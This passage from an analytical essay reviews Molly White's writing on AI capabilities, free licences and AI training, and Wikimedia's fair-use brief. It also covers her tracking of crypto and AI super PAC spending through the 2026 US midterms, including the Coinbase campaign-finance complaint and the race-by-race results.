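AI can now plan a large project. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' achievement was to organise a huge body of work and get every step right. By the end of 2026 AI had also settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, so the claim that it can't produce new ideas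 no longer holds either.

White's mistake here resembles the one in "just a large language model". Her description of how the software is built was roughly correct, but it doesn't support the permanent limit she inferred on what the software could do.

White also criticises AI for harms that don't depend on the tools being bad. She lists the electricity and water that data centres use, and the "ghost labour" of poorly paid contractors who do work that seems automatic. Some of these contractors suffer lasting harm from the material they have to look at. She objects to companies taking training data without asking, and to people using the models for things such as fake videos, sexual harassment, junk websites and workplace surveillance. She worries about people who lose their jobs to software that does those jobs badly. She also asks whether she ought to pay a human proofreader, though she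 had never intended to hire one.

She also has doubts about the benefits. If one person uses AI to write an email and another uses AI to summarise it, perhaps nobody needed the email. This is one of the best passages in the essay, and the objection holds even if the models improve.

White concludes that the benefits "pale in comparison to the costs", but she puts no figure on either. She doesn't estimate how much electricity her proofreading used, or separate the resources used to train a model from those used to answer one more question. Her verdict rested heavily on the benefits being small, and they have since grown a great deal. Some of the harms have grown too. A model that can do a programmer's work is a bigger threat to programmers, and a more capable model is also more useful to criminals. Greater ability also doesn't make up for using people's work without permission. The essay's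 question is still a good one, but answering it now requires new estimates of both the benefits and the harms.

She had also written that nobody can build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on something "kind of useful". The headline of *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is*, in Newton's newsletter Platformer, suggests a different comparison: "Think railroads, not crypto". Railroad investors can lose a fortune and still leave behind tracks that people use. In late November 2026, the latest posts on White's home page were mostly about crypto and political money, and none gave a new assessment of what the models can do.

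### Free licences and AI training

*Wait, not like that*, published in March 2025, is White's most original essay on AI, and the one whose argument depends least on how good the models are. A free licence lets anyone reuse a work, usually on condition that they credit the author. Wikipedia's text and White's crypto entries are published under such licences. White addresses people who released their work this way and then found an AI company training on it. She understands why they feel cheated, but she thinks most of what they want to do about it would make things worse.

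White argues that no licence can rule out every use an author might come to dislike and still leave the work free. An author who wants that much control can keep all rights and negotiate with each person who asks, but then only people with time, money and bargaining power will get permission. A stricter licence probably wouldn't stop AI companies either, since they already train on books and articles whose owners reserve every right. American courts may decide that such training is fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. White says it's "probably best" if they do, because she fears that stronger copyright would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

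Another response is to put the work behind a paywall, a login or a test to block bots. These keep out people who can't pay, people who don't want to give an email address, and disabled people who can't solve the puzzles. In her notes, White adds that telling humans from bots is hard, so any barrier will let some bots in and shut some humans out. She argues that a site's owner has to choose how many readers to lose, though she protects her own site against floods of traffic meant to knock it offline. White thinks a Wikipedia editor has still succeeded if a child learns how compound interest works from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT got it from the editor's article.

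White fears that AI companies will harm Wikipedia itself. Their programs download huge numbers of pages, and the Wikimedia Foundation has to pay for the bandwidth and for engineers to keep the site running. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* adds that the downloading slows the site down for everyone else. A chatbot that answers from Wikipedia without citing it also gives its users no reason to visit, and people who never visit won't fix errors, become editors or see requests for donations. White compares the companies to rather stupid vampires, since they will need an up-to-date Wikipedia to train their next models.

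White wants AI companies to help pay for the free projects they use. One way is through Wikimedia Enterprise, a service the foundation already ran, which sells companies a fast feed of its data. This reduces the load on the public site and helps to pay for it. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the most widely used free licences, was working on "preference signals", a way for authors to state how they want AI companies to use their work. White liked the idea but doubted that companies would comply if they didn't have to. She had herself asked people not to use her freely licensed crypto entries in NFT projects, knowing she couldn't enforce the request. So she wants collective agreements, like those unions win, that would cover money, credit and reinvestment in free projects.

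Bargaining is the hardest of these to picture. Screenwriters can deprive a studio of scripts by striking, but Wikipedia's editors have already released their text under a licence they can't withdraw. If training is fair use, a company doesn't even need the licence. The Wikimedia Foundation can still withhold its fast, reliable feed, so it has something to sell. But that is much less leverage than a union has, and it belongs to the foundation, not the volunteers.

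Some contributors complain more directly that they asked only for credit in return for their work, and AI training ignores that condition. White agrees that companies should give credit, and she mocks those that promise superintelligence soon but call attribution an unsolvable problem. Yet her position on copyright weakens the complaint, because a licence only binds someone who needs permission. If training is fair use, the company never needed permission, and the condition about credit doesn't apply. Credit is also hard to assign in practice, because a model's answer may draw on patterns from millions of pages, and often no single page deserves the credit. It is much easier when a chatbot looks up a page and answers from it, because the software has a record of which page it used.

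The Wikimedia Foundation now makes the same distinction in court. On October 29, 2026, it submitted a brief in The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Wright (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*, describes the brief as an attempt at compromise. The foundation supports the companies on training, which it considers fair use, but says that chatbots fetching pages to answer a question must follow the licence and give credit, according to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*. This is close to what White had proposed. The foundation gives up on credit for training, where it is hardest to assign, but insists on it when a chatbot fetches a page, because a link could bring the reader back to Wikipedia.

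The foundation has been asking for money too. *Mining the commons*, an article in Internet Policy Review, reports that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales publicly urged Google, OpenAI and others in November 2025 to stop scraping and pay for Enterprise, and that licensing deals followed. The deals evidently didn't end the problem. In June 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026), Wales was still telling AI companies to "pay their fair share" because millions of automated requests cost "real money". As of November 2, the judge in the Times case had not decided whether to accept the foundation's brief.

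## Tracking crypto and AI money in US elections

White's work on crypto led her to both AI and AI companies' election spending. Most of the money she tracks goes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Instead, they pay for their own advertisements for or against candidates. Companies can donate directly to super PACs, though federal law bars some donors, including businesses that hold or are negotiating a federal contract.

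### Follow the Crypto and the Coinbase complaint

In 2024, crypto lobbyists told politicians that crypto owners could swing an election. In a survey paid for by the investment company Digital Currency Group, 21% of 1,201 voters in six swing states called crypto a major issue. White analyzed the answers in *Cryptocurrency companies have raised over $135 million to influence US elections* and found that about 40% of the voters who called crypto a major issue didn't feel positively about it, so some of them probably wanted politicians to be harder on it.

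White worried more about the money. Crypto super PACs had already raised more than $137 million, over $117 million of it for Fairshake, whose donors included the exchange Coinbase. Fairshake had spent roughly $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, mostly on attack ads that never mentioned crypto. White took this as a sign that the industry didn't really believe in its own bloc of crypto voters.

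She was already building a site to track the spending, Follow the Crypto, which launched in mid-July 2024, according to DL News. On July 30 she published her biggest election story, *Coinbase appears to have violated campaign finance laws*.

On March 4, 2024, the US Marshals Service, which holds and sells crypto that federal investigators have seized, asked companies to bid to manage it. Coinbase gave Fairshake $25 million on May 30 and won the contract, worth up to $32.5 million, on July 1. The ban on contractors' donations starts when an agency requests proposals and ends when the work does, so by White's account this donation was illegal, as was the $500,000 that Coinbase had given in March to a committee supporting House Republicans. The largest earlier violation she found was $1 million from Marathon Petroleum, which paid an $85,000 fine.

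With help from the advocacy group Public Citizen, White filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, alleging that Coinbase had violated the ban on campaign donations by contractors. *FEC Complaint Alleging Coinbase Violated Contractor Campaign Donation Ban* (White and Claypool, 2024) contains the text of the complaint, dated August 1.

Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, called her article misinformation. He pointed out that the rule covers only contractors paid with "funds appropriated by the Congress", and that the Marshals were paying Coinbase from the Assets Forfeiture Fund, which collects the proceeds of forfeited property. White and Claypool answered four days later that the Supreme Court had said that year that an appropriation is simply a law authorising spending from a specified source of public money for designated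 purposes, and that Congress had passed such a law when it created the fund. They conceded that the contract might not depend on an annual appropriation, but said the rule doesn't require one. Grewal replied that the Court had been discussing the Constitution, and quoted Justice Department staff who called the fund "non-appropriated". White traced the quotation to what appears to be a bulletin from 2013.

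White has the better argument on the wording of the rule. But Grewal is right that the Court wasn't interpreting campaign finance law, and the commission has accepted weaker defences. It dismissed a complaint about a $2.5 million donation from Chevron in 2012 because the government contractor was technically Chevron USA, a subsidiary with the same chief executive and mailing address.

About three months after White's complaint, the commission still had not responded, according to Public Citizen's *FEC Snoozes Through the Election While Allegedly Illegal Coinbase Spending Reaches $50M*. It is unclear whether it ruled later. It could have done so until May 1, 2025, when NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) says it fell below the four members it needs to investigate or fine anyone. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood,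 2026) reports a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters and a Senate vote due on December 7, 2026, on two nominees who would bring the commission back to four members. If the Coinbase case is still open, the commission has until about May 2029 to seek a penalty under a five-year limit.

White kept reporting on Coinbase. Shortly before the 2024 election, she wrote in *Issue 69* that the company had threatened her with legal action and warned that continuing would be "unwise".

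### Tech Influence Watch

In June 2026 White expanded Follow the Crypto to cover AI companies and renamed it Tech Influence Watch. She explained why in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's longtime adviser and spokesman, was also running Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light regulation of AI. Chris Lehane, a Coinbase board member who had helped to set up Fairshake, had become an OpenAI executive and was also one of the people behind Leading the Future. By White's account, when Coinbase employees doubted that crypto voters existed, he told them the company would simply invent these voters. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose co-founder's manifesto she had criticised in 2023, was funding both networks.

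In Ohio in 2024, Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who wanted stricter rules for crypto. It ran advertisements promising that his opponent would bring back manufacturing jobs. White expected AI committees to campaign in the same way, on whatever subject moved voters, while their candidates quietly promised the industry what it wanted.

White found 15 races in which both industries were spending, for a total of $26.5 million. In seven of them, the Republican arms of Fairshake and Leading the Future both spent money, always on the same candidate, which she thought was unlikely to be a coincidence. She may well be right, since the same people run both networks. But two committees that favor electable Republicans friendly to their industries would often choose the same ones without coordinating.

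The site uses the reports that committees must file with the FEC. White's software downloads them and sorts the entries by donor, committee and race, so readers can look up a district and see who is paying for advertisements there. According to her *Colophon*, a note on the site's methods, she attributes a donation to a company if the company gave it or the donor named that company as an employer. She does much of the work manually, such as deciding which executives and investors to include, correcting misspelled names, and hiding the names of junior employees.

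Donations made in cryptocurrency can appear two or three times in the federal data. When Coinbase gave Fairshake $25 million, the filings seemed to show Fairshake returning the money the same day. White asked Fairshake about the entry, and it was an accounting quirk. Fairshake had not returned the money.

Contributions and spending are recorded separately, and adding them together counts money twice. If a company gives Fairshake $1 million, Fairshake passes it to its Republican arm, and that committee spends it on advertising, the same $1 million appears in the filings as a contribution, a transfer and an expenditure. Committees also report advertising within 24 or 48 hours but income only monthly or quarterly, so a committee can seem to have spent more than it raised.

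White explains most of this in Tech Influence Watch's *Frequently asked questions*, but her essay launching the site was less clear. Its subheading says that crypto and AI companies had "spent more than $400 million this cycle to buy Congress". That figure is based on the $408.1 million in contributions reported in Tech Influence Watch's *About*. The total includes money that super PACs were still holding, and executives' donations to ordinary party and campaign committees, which may have little to do with crypto or AI. Just before New York's primaries on June 23, White reported that the two industries' super PACs had spent more than $100 million.

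The site covers only federal elections, although White says AI companies have been spending heavily on state ones. It also can't show money that donors don't have to disclose.

### New York's 12th District

AI companies' money was on both sides of the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. When White launched the site, Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, had spent $6.3 million opposing him. Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network called Public First that Anthropic supports, had spent about $3.5 million supporting him. Bores had raised $2.87 million for his own campaign.

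Both sums grew before the vote, reaching final totals of more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

The side with more AI money lost, but Leading the Future can't claim much of a victory for light regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. It is also unclear whether the group's advertisements caused Bores's defeat, because other groups had already spent $7.6 million supporting Lasher by the time of White's launch essay.

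The networks say their fight is about policy. Leading the Future wants one set of national AI rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. White thinks the fight looks more like a "tug-of war between competitors" over regulation. She describes OpenAI's position as essentially "don't regulate us" and says Anthropic presents its policies, and by extension its product, as the responsible choice. She writes that efforts like Anthropic's "often serve to disadvantage competitors rather than protect the public".

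That is a reasonable suspicion. A safety rule is easier on a company that already does most of what it requires, and a company that markets itself as careful gains if customers worry about carelessness. But White's essay doesn't show that any particular rule Public First supports would hurt rivals without making anyone safer. Until someone does, the commercial motive is a reason to read the group's proposals closely, but they could still be good. The two networks also wanted opposite laws, so the public would be affected by which of them succeeded.

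White describes Think Big as backed by OpenAI. Stan names the donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, alongside Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. The descriptions probably differ because White credits employees' donations to their employer. This practice is useful for finding an industry's money, but a reader could easily mistake one executive's donation for a company decision.

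### The 2026 midterms

On the morning of the election, in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), White put total spending by crypto and AI super PACs at about $250 million. Crypto super PACs had spent $170.5 million across 100 seats, nearly three-quarters of it helping Republicans. AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 seats. More of that money helped Democrats, but a large part of the difference came from the New York primary, where every dollar for or against Bores counts as helping a Democrat.

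The next day she published the results in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). In the twelve competitive races called by then, the side that these committees backed had lost nine. AI committees had put money into nine of the twelve:

| Race | AI committees' money, by White's count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
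| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Marshall lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
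| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat), in the primary, from a group focused on regulating AI | Rutinel won |
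| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Ricketts won |

Democrats won eight of these nine races, regardless of which kind of AI committee took part. Public First, which wants more regulation, lost in Alabama when it backed a Republican and won in Colorado when it opposed one. Party explains the results much better than AI policy does. *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) calls the election a "massive blue wave" that gave Democrats both the House and the Senate.

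White counted $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. About $64 million of the losing money was spent by the crypto industry to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate. Without that race, the winning side had more than twice as much money as the losing side.

A Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White challenged that claim on November 13 in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Her total of 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%, is close to Fairshake's. The two counts differ by one race and two wins, perhaps because some results were still uncertain or because White and Fairshake define a race differently.

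Both figures can be right because Fairshake's candidates were expected to win four-fifths of their races. A committee that backs enough safe incumbents will have a high success rate even if its advertisements change no votes. Fairshake's success rate in competitive races was 56%. Its record is worse when measured in dollars, because about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates.

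White's figures are hard to check against the press because so many reporters use them. Gil and Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, both rely on her tracker, and Stan's $79 million for AI also comes from her. The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, quoted by Steinhorn (2026) in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing*, made a separate count. It found that eight large crypto and AI super PACs had spent over $100 million on more than 70 congressional elections by July 28. White had reported that spending passed $100 million about five weeks earlier, but she tracked a longer list of committees, so the two counts are compatible. This supports her summer figures but can't confirm the final total, because nearly all the Ohio money came later. Figures for individual races don't always match. For example, Stan reports $4.8 million for Graham in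 South Carolina, about $700,000 more than White does.

The money may have had an effect despite the losses, because an advertising campaign can win votes and still fall short, especially in a year when the other party is winning nearly everywhere. Similarly, White wrote in 2024 that crypto's strategy had "worked" because its candidates won, but they might have won without the money. Brown lost that year with $40 million spent against him and won two years later with $64 million spent against him, so the amount of money evidently didn't settle either race.

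White thinks voters punish this kind of spending once they learn about it. After two Illinois Democrats won their primaries despite millions of crypto dollars spent against them, she wasn't sure whether they had benefited from a backlash or were just strong candidates. She considers the November results clearer evidence, but a Democratic wave would have produced many of the same outcomes. The ballot measures that Stan mentions, in which voters rejected AI data centres 40 times out of 41, are better evidence of a backlash because voters weren't choosing between parties' candidates. However, they don't show how voters react to super PACs.

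Money can also influence the people who win, and White's argument about safe seats depends on this. In *Issue 111* (2026) she noted that all 32 House candidates Fairshake had endorsed were incumbents, and that all but four held safe seats. They included French Hill, who chaired the committee that oversees financial services. Helping a candidate in a safe seat doesn't change who wins. In White's view the spending buys loyalty or rewards it, and lawmakers who see $40 million spent against a colleague learn what they might face if they oppose the industry.

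Election results can't test that, and a friendly vote in Congress doesn't settle it, because Fairshake may choose people who already agree with it. The midterms did make some of these friendships less useful to the industry. Hill will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the House, and Brown has shown that a senator can survive the industry's largest attack. In October, according to Stan, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The crypto committees still have money for the next election. By Grigera Naón's figures, they spent about $170 million of roughly $260 million, leaving about $90 million.
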